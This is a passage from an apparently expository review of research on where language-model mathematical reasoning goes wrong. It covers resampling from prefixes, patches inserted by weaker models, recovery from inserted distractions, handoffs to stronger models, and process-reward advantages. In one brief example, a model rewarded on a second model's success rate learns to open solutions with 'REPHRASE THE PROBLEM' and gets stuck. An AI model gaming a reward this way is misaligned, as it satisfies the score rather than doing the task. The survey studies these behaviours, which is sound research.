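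The token limit is a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. The prefix and its continuation together had to fit within 8,192 tokens, and solutions without a final answer counted as wrong. On AIME 2024 problems with this limit, the model's solutions averaged about 7,680 tokens, so many probably hit the limit before finishing. If a trace used all 8,192 tokens, a cut at 80% leaves about 1,640 for the rest of the solution. The success rate could then fall sharply even if every line of the prefix were correct.

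This is more plausible because Jeon and colleagues also report that doubling the token limit, without any intervention, recovered more than 20 percentage points of accuracy. Many of the original failures may therefore have been unfinished solutions with no wrong step. Giving every continuation the same number of new tokens, regardless of prefix length, would distinguish between the two explanations.

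They also trained a small network to choose the cut. Its input is the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model than those whose reasoning is cut, and they trained it to select cuts after which the larger model succeeds. After the cut, the program sends the larger model a new message, "Resolve this concisely." Average accuracy over four models and six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. The learned cuts did better than random cuts or a fresh start. A network trained on one model's traces worked nearly as well on another's, with an average gain of 17.2 points instead of 18.2.

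So a small model can help to choose where a larger one should resume. But the network's training rewards success after the new message, and a good place to resume isn't necessarily where the error is. The benefit also depended on the tight token limit, and disappeared in both Qwen3 models when the limit was tripled. Sending a message worked better than inserting words such as "Wait" or "turtle" into the model's own reasoning, which left success close to that of continuing unaided. A longer passage from a weaker model might have more effect.

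Uncertainty might offer a quicker way to find critical steps. Zhu and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's predictions rose at the onset of a failure. However, Jeon and colleagues found that entropy was generally high right after paragraph breaks. In Qwen3-4B's failed traces, median entropy was 0.61 right after these breaks and 0.008 elsewhere. A single spike at the start of a paragraph is therefore weak evidence of an error, and a fair test has to compare it with the starts of other paragraphs.

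### Keeping more and more of a wrong solution

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make a comparison that helps with the question of length. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Zhu and colleagues and 131 questions that the model got right only some of the time. For each question they took one wrong solution, kept the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and sampled 32 continuations from each prefix. They then did the same with a correct solution.

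The model succeeded 50.3% of the time when given only the question, 38.3% when also given the first 30% of a wrong solution, and 70.3% when also given the first 30% of a correct one. The content of the prefix therefore makes a large difference, and length alone doesn't lower success.

A 12-point fall looks small if 85% of failures have already begun by then. The two studies used different problems, and errors may come later in Kim and colleagues' easier set. The model may also recover from many early errors.

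Their average curve declines gradually, but individual solutions might still fail suddenly. Suppose the success rate drops from 50% to zero at the 20% mark for half the solutions and at the 60% mark for the other half. The average then falls from 50% to 25% to zero, even though each solution fails all at once. With 32 continuations, the estimates for a single solution have a standard error of up to 9 points, so individual curves are too noisy to show small changes. Kim and colleagues also note that the success rate need not decline steadily as the prefix gets longer. In the example solution, it rises at step 3, where the model corrects its own miscount.

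Kim and colleagues wanted to train models to recover from mistakes. They took problems that the model almost always solved, found a rare wrong solution to each, and cut it at the point from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%. They then trained the model to continue from these prefixes. After training, starting from the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered success by 6.5 points, from 53.4% to 46.9%. A simpler version, which always cut the wrong solution halfway through, took less compute, and success then fell by 3.3 points.

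Training can therefore move the last point from which recovery is likely. The comparison isn't exact, because each model continued from its own wrong solutions, which may have differed in how misleading they were. The trained models also gained less from the start of a correct solution, reaching about 65% compared with 70.3% for the original model, so they may just depend less on the preceding text. The critical step could also be different if another model continued the same text.

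A model can be at risk of ending with a wrong answer even after it has found the right one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) selected 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have answered correctly if stopped, and sampled four new continuations from each. At 348 of these points, all four kept the right answer. At 12 of the points, the original solution had gone on to a wrong answer. Only 47.9% of the new continuations from those 12 points kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% from the other points. Twelve points is a small sample, but an earlier test with eight continuations per point gave almost the same result (50.0% and 97.9%). In those 12 solutions, the text before the wrong answer had already made the model much less likely to keep the right one.

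## What happens when a weaker model writes into a stronger model's reasoning?

Continuing a solution many times with the same model shows only what that model is likely to write by itself. If its continuations almost never address a gap in its plan, even a hundred of them may not reveal that a short reminder would have been enough for it to solve the problem. A second model could supply that reminder even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. Wang and colleagues based a test on this idea.

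### The repair test

1. The target model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, writes a solution, and a program keeps the beginning as the prefix.
2. The weaker model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, reads the problem and the prefix and writes a text patch of a few words.
3. The program inserts the patch after the prefix, and the target model continues to a final answer.
4. A verifier checks that answer.

For comparison, the target model also continues from the same prefix without a patch.

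In the earlier counting example, suppose the target model's prefix ends with "Now I add the two counts", and the weaker model adds "But multiples of 10 are in both lists." The target model then itself subtracts the ten numbers it would have counted twice and reaches 60 instead of 70.

This solution had a "reasoning bug" by Wang and colleagues' definition, because a short insertion repaired it. The insertion doesn't have to mention the mistake. "Let me list the numbers instead" might also lead to 60, and the failure would still count as a bug.

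Because the two models are about the same size, the test can show that a weaker model helps, but not that a smaller one does. Gemma trailed the target model by more on the harder problems. With greedy decoding, it solved 72.6% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the target model solved 85.6%. On the much harder AIME 2024, Gemma solved 6.7% and the target model solved 53.3%.

### How precisely a repair locates the failure

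Wang and colleagues give the positions of their cuts only for the runs that produced training data. In those runs, they cut each solution after 100, 200 and 400 tokens, and the weaker model wrote 16 patches at each cut. The weaker model could write up to 32 tokens per patch, but the program trimmed each patch to 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. The target model then continued for up to 8,192 tokens.

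In the traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected from another model, a sentence averaged 29 tokens, so cuts at tokens 100, 200 and 400 would come after about 3, 7 and 14 sentences. Suppose patches repair a solution at the first two cuts but not the third. Something in the seven or so sentences between the last two cuts has probably made the solution harder to repair, but the test can't identify the sentence. If patches work at all three cuts, the failure may start after token 400, or it may start earlier and be easy to override. If they work at none, the target model may be unable to solve the problem, or the patches may have been poor.

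No cut comes after token 400, less than a tenth of the way through an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' collection. More cuts would locate a failure more precisely, but three cuts with 16 patches each already require 48 continuations per problem. Running the target model takes almost all of the time. In an average training step, writing the patches took 8 seconds and checking the continuations took 1,182 seconds.

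A single continuation is also too little evidence to judge an individual patch. In the training procedure, Wang and colleagues count a patch as successful if the continuation after it is correct, and their formula uses only one continuation per patch. If the target model succeeds half the time from some prefix, whichever patch follows, about eight of the 16 patches will look successful by chance, and comparing them with the rest would not help explain the failure. An investigator who wants to know whether a particular patch works needs to sample several continuations after it, as when estimating the success rate of a prefix.

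### Sixteen more problems out of 822

The main comparison uses only problems from five mathematics benchmarks that the target model got wrong under greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues measured pass@16 with and without patches, and they report percentages for all problems together and for two of the benchmarks. The counts below and the entire last row were calculated from those percentages, the benchmark sizes and the target model's accuracy.

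| Problems the target model had failed | Number | Solved without a patch | Solved with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 822 | 199 (24.21%) | 215 (26.16%) |
| Omni-Hard | 422 | 87 (20.62%) | 100 (23.70%) |
| AIME 2025 | 21 | 12 (57.14%) | 13 (61.90%) |
| The other three benchmarks | 379 | 100 (26.4%) | 102 (26.9%) |

The largest gain in percentage points was on AIME 2025, which reflects one additional solved problem. Thirteen of the 16 additional problems solved come from Omni-Hard, a selection of very difficult olympiad-level problems. Patches made almost no difference on the other three benchmarks.

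The 16 is a net figure, so its reliability depends on how many problems changed in each direction. If 20 problems became solvable and 4 stopped being solvable, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 60 became solvable and 44 stopped being solvable, a difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Numbers like these are quite possible, because if the target model solves a problem in 5% of continuations, two runs without any patches would disagree about it roughly half the time. Wang and colleagues report neither the number of changes in each direction nor error bars.

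A rise in pass@16 also doesn't show that patches helped on average. Suppose again that the target model solves a problem in 5% of continuations. Now each of 16 continuations gets a different patch. One patch raises the success rate to 80%, and the other fifteen lower it to zero. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success rises from 56% to 80%. The one good patch might reveal a lot about the failure. But anything that makes the continuations more varied can raise pass@16 in the same way, including text with no useful content.

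### What the missing controls would separate

This comparison only compares patches from the weaker model with no patch. It doesn't include patches from the target model itself or irrelevant text. Each of the following insertions would rule out a different explanation for the extra repairs.

| Inserted after the same prefix | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| A patch of the same length from the target model | Whether the text needs to come from another model |
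| Irrelevant text of the same length | Whether the content of the patch matters |
| A bare "But", or the instructions around a patch without the patch | Whether a prompt to reconsider is enough |
| The weaker model's patches, minus any that state the answer | Whether the weaker model guided the reasoning or gave away the result |

In one training experiment, Wang and colleagues let the target model write its own patches, but they report only the trained model's accuracy, not how many failures the patches repaired. *InT* (2026) describes one way for a model to correct itself. Given a reference solution, the model checks its own solution step by step, picks the first incorrect step and writes a replacement. Gemma had no reference solution, so a fair comparison would have to leave the reference out.

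A prompt to reconsider could well have an effect. When Wang and colleagues construct their training targets, they tell the target model that the patch is optional guidance, to be used only if mathematically helpful. If the repair test used the same wording, the patched runs contained an instruction that the unpatched runs lacked.

Appending a single word, without any instruction, can lead a model to correct its own error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error when someone else presents it. On school mathematics problems, appending "But" after the model's own error raised average accuracy to 0.61, from about 0.18 as inferred from the reported relative change. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarises the benchmark's result for "Wait".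 Across fourteen open models, the failure rate specific to a model's own errors averaged 64.5%, and appending "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%.

These models had a visible error immediately before the added word, which makes correction easier than in a long solution with no obvious mistake. Jeon and colleagues found that inserting "Wait" into failed traces helped little. A study therefore has to measure the effect of a marker such as "Wait" on its own, using the same model and failures as the patches.

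The last control in the table addresses another possible shortcut, in which Gemma's patch gives the target model the answer. Sixteen tokens are enough to say "So the answer is 60." Gemma solved 9.1% of Omni-Hard without help, or about 48 of its 529 problems. If the target model had failed on many of those, patches that contained the answer could account for the whole gain of 13 problems. An early cut makes this less likely, because Gemma has only a few tokens to reach an answer, but Wang and colleagues don't report checking for it.

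As with Jeon and colleagues' traces, some of the failures may have been solutions cut off by the token limit, which a patch could make short enough to finish. Counting the unpatched continuations that ran out of tokens would show how many there were.

### Irrelevant text in solutions that were going well

Existing experiments include several of these controls, but they use problems that the models could already solve. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, 2026) tested nine open models trained for long reasoning. They collected 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, cut each solution at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the last step before the cut or added a new one. The insertions included a sound step by another model, a wrong step, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters and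 the opening of a solution on an unrelated topic. They then sampled eight continuations.

In most cases, nearly all problems still had at least five correct continuations out of eight. The type of insertion made little difference, and the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) recovered least well. In one example, after the Wikipedia text was inserted, a model wrote that the text was about the Civil War and then returned to its two-digit number.

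What the models wrote after an insertion makes the irrelevant-text control more important. Normally, about 15% of sentences express doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share jumped right after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. One continuation began with "Wait" and checked the inserted step before accepting it, though the step came from another model and was correct. Inserting unrelated text into a failed solution might therefore make a model recheck its work and find the mistake on its own, which would count as a repair.

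von Recum and colleagues couldn't observe such repairs, because they started from solutions that were heading for the right answer. Their results suggest that a short irrelevant patch would seldom ruin a good solution. They can't show how many bad ones it would rescue.

Irrelevant text also affects how much a model writes. The Wikipedia paragraph made solutions 53% to 167% longer for most models, and far longer for two. This added length would matter under a tight token limit.

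### Recovery from longer distractions

Models vary much more when the inserted text is long. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their recoverability test used 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models had answered correctly in eight out of eight attempts. They kept between 0% and 80% of a model's own reasoning, added "Wait. Let me think", and then inserted the first fifth of the same model's reasoning on a different question. A model that continued from the inserted text would answer the wrong question.

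On average, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time. This rate varied widely between models, and the variation had little to do with how good they were at mathematics.

| Model | Average on five mathematics benchmarks | Recovery | Recovery when the distraction comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1% | 85.6% | 81.5% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% |
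| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% |

The model with the best benchmark average recovered about a third of the time, while one of the smallest almost always recovered. Recovery rates were similar when the distractions came from other models (97.5% for Qwen3-1.7B and 25.2% for LIMO-32B), so the effect doesn't depend on the text being in the model's own style.

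Most models did worst when the distraction came before any of their own reasoning. Li and Goyal suspected that the models needed their usual opening paragraph, in which they restate the question. Keeping that paragraph raised R1-Qwen-32B's recovery from a distraction at the start from 21.0% to 74.5%. But it lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's recovery from 95.5% to 66.0% when the distraction came at the 80% mark.

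The length of the distraction probably explains much of the difference from von Recum and colleagues' results. A fifth of a 4,000-token solution is 800 tokens, while their unrelated openings were often about a sentence long. When Li and Goyal doubled the length of the distraction on a separate set of questions, recovery at the 20% mark fell from 40.8% to 26.0% in R1-Qwen-1.5B but barely changed in Qwen3-1.7B.

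A model's training also affects how well it recovers from inserted text. Li and Goyal trained small models only on correct solutions from three larger ones. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often than the others, although they did about as well on ordinary problems. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 percentage points and their accuracy on ordinary problems by only 5 to 8.

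The repair rate depends on both the original failure and how the model responds to text it didn't write, which makes a repair harder to interpret. Suppose two target models make the same mistake and receive the same helpful patch. One tends to follow whatever comes last in its reasoning, so it uses the patch and reaches the right answer. The other tends to return to its earlier reasoning, which protects it from distractions but also leads it back to the mistake. An investigator would record a reasoning bug in the first model but not in the second, even though the original failures were identical.

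The evidence for this is indirect. Li and Goyal interrupted solutions that were going well with long distractions about a different question, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted a dozen words into solutions that were going badly. Li and Goyal also tested models trained to write long reasoning with frequent self-correction. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) also used in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* and describe as a model without such training. Nobody has run Li and Goyal's distraction test on this model, though adding it to the repair experiment would take fairly little extra work.

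### Correct guidance that models don't use

Li and Goyal also tested whether models benefit from good text. They chose mathematics problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and gave it the first 20% to 80% of the reasoning from a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B). Ten of the 15 models had enough of these problems to test. On the problems that all ten found hard, their success rates with guidance were between 3.0% and 9.2%.

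The average was higher, at 26.7%, on each model's own set of hard problems. But 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the correct answer. Some of the remaining successes may have come without help, since these sets include problems that a model solves once in eight tries. Models sometimes rejected a correct answer contained in the passage. With 80% of the stronger model's reasoning, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of its problems, although 46.2% of the passages contained the answer.

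Li and Goyal attribute the low rates to the models' limited ability rather than the unfamiliar style of the text. They point out that models given the same kind of guidance on problems they could already solve were right at least 98% of the time. This shows that correct foreign text does little harm, but not that the models can use it, because they didn't need it on those problems.

A patch can therefore fail even when its content is right. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted the complete correct solution at different points in a model's reasoning on AIME 2024 problems. The models often kept writing, questioned the solution and sometimes discarded it. On one problem, a model accepted the answer only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, writing that it might be correct given the time available. The researchers call the work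 preliminary, and they tested only three models on one small benchmark. They illustrate the rejections mostly with individual problems, so the overall rejection rate is unclear.

Mahdavi and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used hints to produce training data. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with a reference solution. When Qwen's solution stalled, a program cut it after the last useful paragraph and inserted a hint. In early runs, Qwen either ended its reasoning immediately or rejected the hint, opening the next paragraph with a word like "Wait" or "But" and returning to its previous approach. Such words can also make a model correct its own error.

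To prevent this, they rewrote each hint in Qwen's style and began it with a statement that the reasoning wasn't finished. For the next 200 tokens, the program also prevented the model from ending its reasoning or writing any word on a list of such openings. They made the hints gradually more explicit, and the most explicit ones carried out the step the model was stuck on.

Of 2,500 problems, Qwen solved 768 without help and another 1,362 with hints. On the remaining 370, it ignored or contradicted every hint. The hints came from a strong model with access to the solution, so the number of repairs doesn't indicate what a weaker model could achieve. The procedure shows how much effort it can take to get a model to use a correct hint. So if patches fail in a simpler test, such as Wang and colleagues', that is weak evidence that they missed the mistake.

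Some models follow inserted text much more readily when it doesn't contradict a line of argument. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used questions whose answers almost always include a particular element, and inserted hints against that element into the models' reasoning. The share of answers that included it fell by 73 to 92 percentage points. Given the same hints, the Qwen models included it in fewer than 15% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% with an extreme hint and 44% with a plausible one.

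### Inheriting a weaker model's whole attempt

A stronger model may also have to continue a weaker one's work at much greater length. In one of von Recum and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B took over a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions 30% of the way through. For 97.1% of the problems, at least five of its eight continuations were correct, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own solutions. Both models could solve all of these problems, so the weaker model's text contained little to mislead QwQ-32B.

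The results are less encouraging for coding agents, which work through a task in dozens of steps. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) started a cheaper, weaker model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and switched to a stronger model partway through. The stronger model received either the full record of the weaker model's work or only the code it had changed. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over seven switching points and limited to runs that included a switch.

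| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Stronger model continues with the full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model continues with only the changed code | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |

When given the full record, the stronger models gained less than half the advantage they would have had working alone. Removing the text but keeping the code improved results by 12 points for GPT and 3 for Claude. The weaker model's reasoning seems to have led the stronger one to use approaches it would otherwise have avoided. Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so the 3-point difference is less certain.

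The weaker model's text isn't always a burden. On questions that required searching the web, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 95.8% of its advantage with the full record. For these questions, the weaker model's text included search results that the stronger model could use.

A full record is far longer than a patch and contains many more wrong turns. In the coding test, Ganz and colleagues also tried replacing the record with a summary by the weaker model. With the summary, Opus solved 71.8% of the problems and Sol solved 68.8%. Sol's score was hardly better than with the full record and 11 points worse than with no text from the weaker model, so shortening the text did not remove most of the harm for Sol.

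## When does a weaker model reveal more than a stronger one?

A second model can also continue the target model's unfinished solution from several points, without adding anything to the target's own reasoning, and an investigator can compare its success rates across them. When the target model writes the continuations, as in the resampling experiments, a bad step shows up only if the target seldom recovers from it. A weaker model may recover less often, so its success rate may fall further at the same step.

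Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Rewarding Progress* which second models are useful for scoring steps this way. They wanted the scores for search and training, but an investigator diagnosing a failure would measure the same quantity.

### Scoring a step by the change it makes

Let $Q^\mu(s)$ be the continuation success rate of a second model $\mu$ from the prefix $s$. If the target model then writes the step $a$, the advantage of that step under the second model is

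$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s + a) - Q^\mu(s)$$

A step that raises the second model's success rate from 0.30 to 0.50 has an advantage of 0.20. A step that only restates the question has an advantage near zero, even when the success rate is high. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model for the second model's success rate instead of the advantage, it learned to begin its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and got stuck there.

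The correct answer to the earlier counting problem is 60. The table shows made-up success rates for three choices of second model, each continuing the solution that ended in 70.

| Prefix ends with | Strong model | Middling model | Very weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 3. "No, 100 / 5 = 20, so there are 20." | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 4. "Now I add the two counts." | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
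| 5. "50 + 20 = 70." | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 6. "So 70 numbers qualify." | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| The finished solution | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The strong model recovers from every prefix, so its success rate falls only when the solution ends and it can no longer recover. The very weak model almost never succeeds, so its rate can barely fall. Only the mid-strength model gives step 4 a large negative advantage, −0.40.

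The changes in each column add up to minus the starting rate, because each step's change starts where the previous one ended. In a successful solution, they add up to 1 minus the starting rate. The total therefore depends only on the outcome and a constant, and the second model determines how the total is divided among the steps.

This also helps to explain a theoretical result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that the advantages of any second model, however weak or strong, can serve as training rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Success rates used as rewards have no such guarantee. The proof requires accurate advantages, though, and with a limited number of continuations, the very weak model's fall from 0.02 to 0.01 would be indistinguishable from noise.

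### Two conditions for a useful second model

According to Setlur and colleagues, the second model's advantages should vary across the steps that the target model might take from a given prefix, and they should not conflict too strongly with the target's own advantages. A second model that meets both conditions is "complementary" to the target.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much the target model improves in one training update that rewards both its own success and the second model's advantages. Informally,

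$$\text{improvement} \gtrsim \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the target model, $\gamma$ is the size of the update, and the sign $\gtrsim$ leaves out constant factors. The variance measures how well the second model separates the steps. The second term is positive when the two models tend to favour the same steps and negative when they favour opposite ones. (The last two lines of the published proof have a minus sign before this term, but the line they follow from has a plus, and only a plus fits the argument.)

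Suppose the target model chooses between two steps with equal probability, and its advantages for them are 0.05 and −0.05. If it also serves as the second model, both terms are 0.0025 and the bracket is 0.005. A second model with advantages of 0.20 and −0.20 gives 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, ten times as much. If the second model's preferences are reversed, at −0.20 and 0.20, the result is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, so a mild conflict lowers the bracket but leaves it positive. But if the target's advantages were 0.30 and −0.30, the reversed second model would give 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, and the theorem would no longer guarantee any improvement.

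The formula doesn't require the second model to be better than the target at solving problems, but it does rest on idealised assumptions. It assumes that the success rates are known exactly, and that the update is very small and accounts for every possible next step, including those the target didn't sample. It also assumes that the target has a separate adjustable probability for every step after every prefix, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them.

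The theorem is also about training, while an investigator uses the second condition differently. When a second model disagrees with the target, the target may have made an error from which it usually recovers, or the second model may equally have failed to follow a correct step.

### Several attempts instead of one

Setlur and colleagues also vary the strength of the second model without changing its weights. They let a model make $K$ attempts from a prefix and count it as successful if at least one attempt is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability $Q$, the new success rate is

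$$1 - (1 - Q)^K$$

Take two possible next steps, one leading to a success rate of 0.1 and the other to 0.3.

| Attempts (K) | Rate after the worse step | Rate after the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A few extra attempts widen the gap, but with 32 attempts the model almost always succeeds from either step. If the single-attempt success rates were 0.6 and 0.8, even a second attempt would narrow the gap, from 0.20 to 0.12.

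A weaker model can reveal more when the gap between its success rates is easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose the target model has the success rates in the table's last row and a weaker model has those in the first. With 64 continuations after each step, the weaker model's gap of 0.20 is about three standard errors. The target model's gap of 0.03 is only about one and a half, so it could easily be due to chance.

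Extra attempts add no information about the steps, though, for an investigator who already knows the target model's success rates. The formula increases with $Q$, so the better step stays better for every $K$, and Setlur and colleagues calculate the rates for several attempts from those for one. Rescaling can still help a search that adds the advantage to another score, but only a model with different abilities can rank the steps differently.

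### What the Gemma experiments compared

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy task, in which a small network had to produce a sequence containing a hidden run of five symbols. They built second models of adjustable strength and used their exact advantages as rewards. The network began at a strength of about 5, on a scale where higher is stronger. Second models between 8 and 15, all stronger than the network at the start, helped it learn, and one of strength 10 was enough to train it to 100% accuracy. Below 8 or above 15, the advantages were close to zero at most points.

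They then further trained three sizes of Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B), on the MATH dataset. In the search experiments, the target model proposed three next steps for each unfinished solution, and a program kept the 16 highest-scoring candidates. Each score was the target model's predicted success rate plus a weighted advantage under the second model.

| Use | Target model | Second models compared | Best |
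|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2B | 2B, 9B, 27B | 9B |
| Search | 9B | 2B, 9B, 27B | 27B |
| Search | 27B | 2B, 9B, 27B | 9B |
| Reinforcement learning | 2B | 2B, 9B | 2B |
| Reinforcement learning | 9B | 2B, 9B | 2B |

The third row is most relevant to diagnosis because a weaker model scored the 27B model's steps better than the 27B model did. But the only stronger model in that comparison was the 27B target itself, so the result doesn't show that a weaker second model beats a stronger independent one. The two smaller targets both did best in search with a second model stronger than themselves.

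Setlur and colleagues chose the weight on the advantage by using each target as its own second model, which if anything should have favoured the 27B model over the 9B one. Another part of the design may have favoured the 9B model. During the search, the program used networks to predict success rates instead of sampling new continuations. These networks were all further-trained versions of the 9B model, so they may have learned to predict its success more accurately than the 27B model's.

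In reinforcement learning, the 2B model was the best second model for both targets. For the 2B target, a second model of the same size worked better than a larger one, whereas the larger one had worked better in search. The best second model therefore depends on the use as well as the target. The targets kept changing during training and surpassed both second models within a few updates, but the predicted advantages continued to help even though they stayed fixed. Final accuracy was more than 7% higher than with rewards for correct answers alone.

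All of these experiments used models from 2024 and one mathematics dataset. They measured how many problems the target model solved, but did not check whether the steps with the most negative advantages contained errors.

### Comparisons with human labels

Later studies come closer to testing whether a second model can diagnose errors. They use PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked each step as correct or incorrect. The studies classify a step as correct if at least one of the second model's continuations from it succeeds. Comparing these classifications with the human labels tests whether success identifies correct steps, not whether a step made progress.

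*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a stronger model's correct answer hides an earlier error. A problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. A partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10 and uses these factors to set up two equations. The weaker model solves the equations, gets fractions and reports a wrong answer. The stronger model infers that the numbers should be whole, finds the correct factors, 19 and 7, and reaches the right answer, 205. If a step is judged by whether the stronger model can reach the right answer from it, the wrong factorisation counts as correct.

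On average, however, the stronger model's labels were more accurate. With eight continuations per step on 50 randomly chosen problems, labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct matched the human labels 83.4% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A weaker model often fails even after a correct step, and these false alarms can outweigh the extra errors it exposes.

Keeping only the steps on which the two models agreed raised accuracy to 94.1%. If their mistakes were independent, the agreed labels would be right 94.7% of the time and would cover about 69% of the steps. The observed accuracy is close to this, which suggests that the models seldom mislabelled the same steps. However, this method leaves the disputed steps unlabelled, and those include errors like the factorisation.

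*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares more models, all from the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false positives. The last column shows the results after a 7B judge model discarded successes in which the continuation had explicitly corrected the step being tested.

| Model that writes the continuations | F1 | F1 after discarding self-corrections |
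|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Math-7B | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| 7B-Instruct | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| 14B-Instruct | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| 32B-Instruct | 0.549 | 0.680 |

The smallest model produced the best labels, and the largest did much worse. Discarding self-corrections cut the gap between them from 0.15 to 0.05, so the larger model's ability to repair errors seems to explain much of the gap. With a 14B judge, the gap fell only to 0.10.

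Size probably isn't the main reason for the ranking. The top two models specialise in mathematics, while the other three are general assistants. Among the assistants, the 7B model did worst. In the instruction-tuned versions of the two mathematics models, the order reversed, with the 7B model scoring 0.671 and the 1.5B model 0.650. Accuracy varied less than F1, from 0.61 to 0.67 across all the models tested. These results are better evidence that self-correction hides errors than that a weaker model is generally the better choice.

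### Small and large models with the same weaknesses

A weaker model's mistakes can also be informative, even when it has no access to the target model's reasoning. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from small models and used them to warn larger models from the same family.

Wu and colleagues gave about 15,000 training questions from GSM8K and MATH to three Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, assigned each wrong answer to one or more failure types, such as skipped steps or overcounting, and wrote a short critique of it. The frequencies of these types make up a model's failure profile. They then compiled the same profile for a large model in each family and compared the rankings of failure types.

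| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation | Shared among the ten commonest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, each alone | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 to 0.84 | 7 or 8 |
| Qwen, pooled | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Llama, each alone | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 to 0.81 | 7 or 8 |
| Llama, pooled | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 9 |
| Llama, pooled | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 | 4 |
| Qwen, pooled | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.43 | 4 |

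GPT-4o-mini labelled every model's errors, and using the same annotator could make the profiles look alike. The low correlations between families suggest that this isn't the main explanation for the similarity. In a sample of 100 answers, human annotators also agreed with GPT-4o-mini nearly as well as with each other. The advantage of pooling is less certain. If the correlations cover the 20 failure types in the default scheme, the 95% interval around 0.91 is roughly 0.78 to 0.96, which includes the results for the single models.

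To use the profiles, a program finds the small models' most common failure types and puts up to five matching wrong answers, with their critiques, into the large model's prompt. On MATH, Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.0% with this method, compared with 80.5% when given five correct worked examples and 83.2% when the majority answer was taken from five attempts. The 0.8-point gain over the best alternative was small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018). On GSM8K, the gain over the best alternative was 0.4 points (p = 0.083).

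In control experiments on MATH, the score was 81.0% with the small models' wrong answers but no critiques, 81.4% with general critiques, and 81.6% with critiques whose failure labels were shuffled. Most of the improvement therefore comes from matching the critiques to common failures. But the small models supply only the wrong answers and their frequencies. GPT-4o-mini diagnoses the failures, so the method doesn't show that a weak model can explain a stronger one's mistakes.

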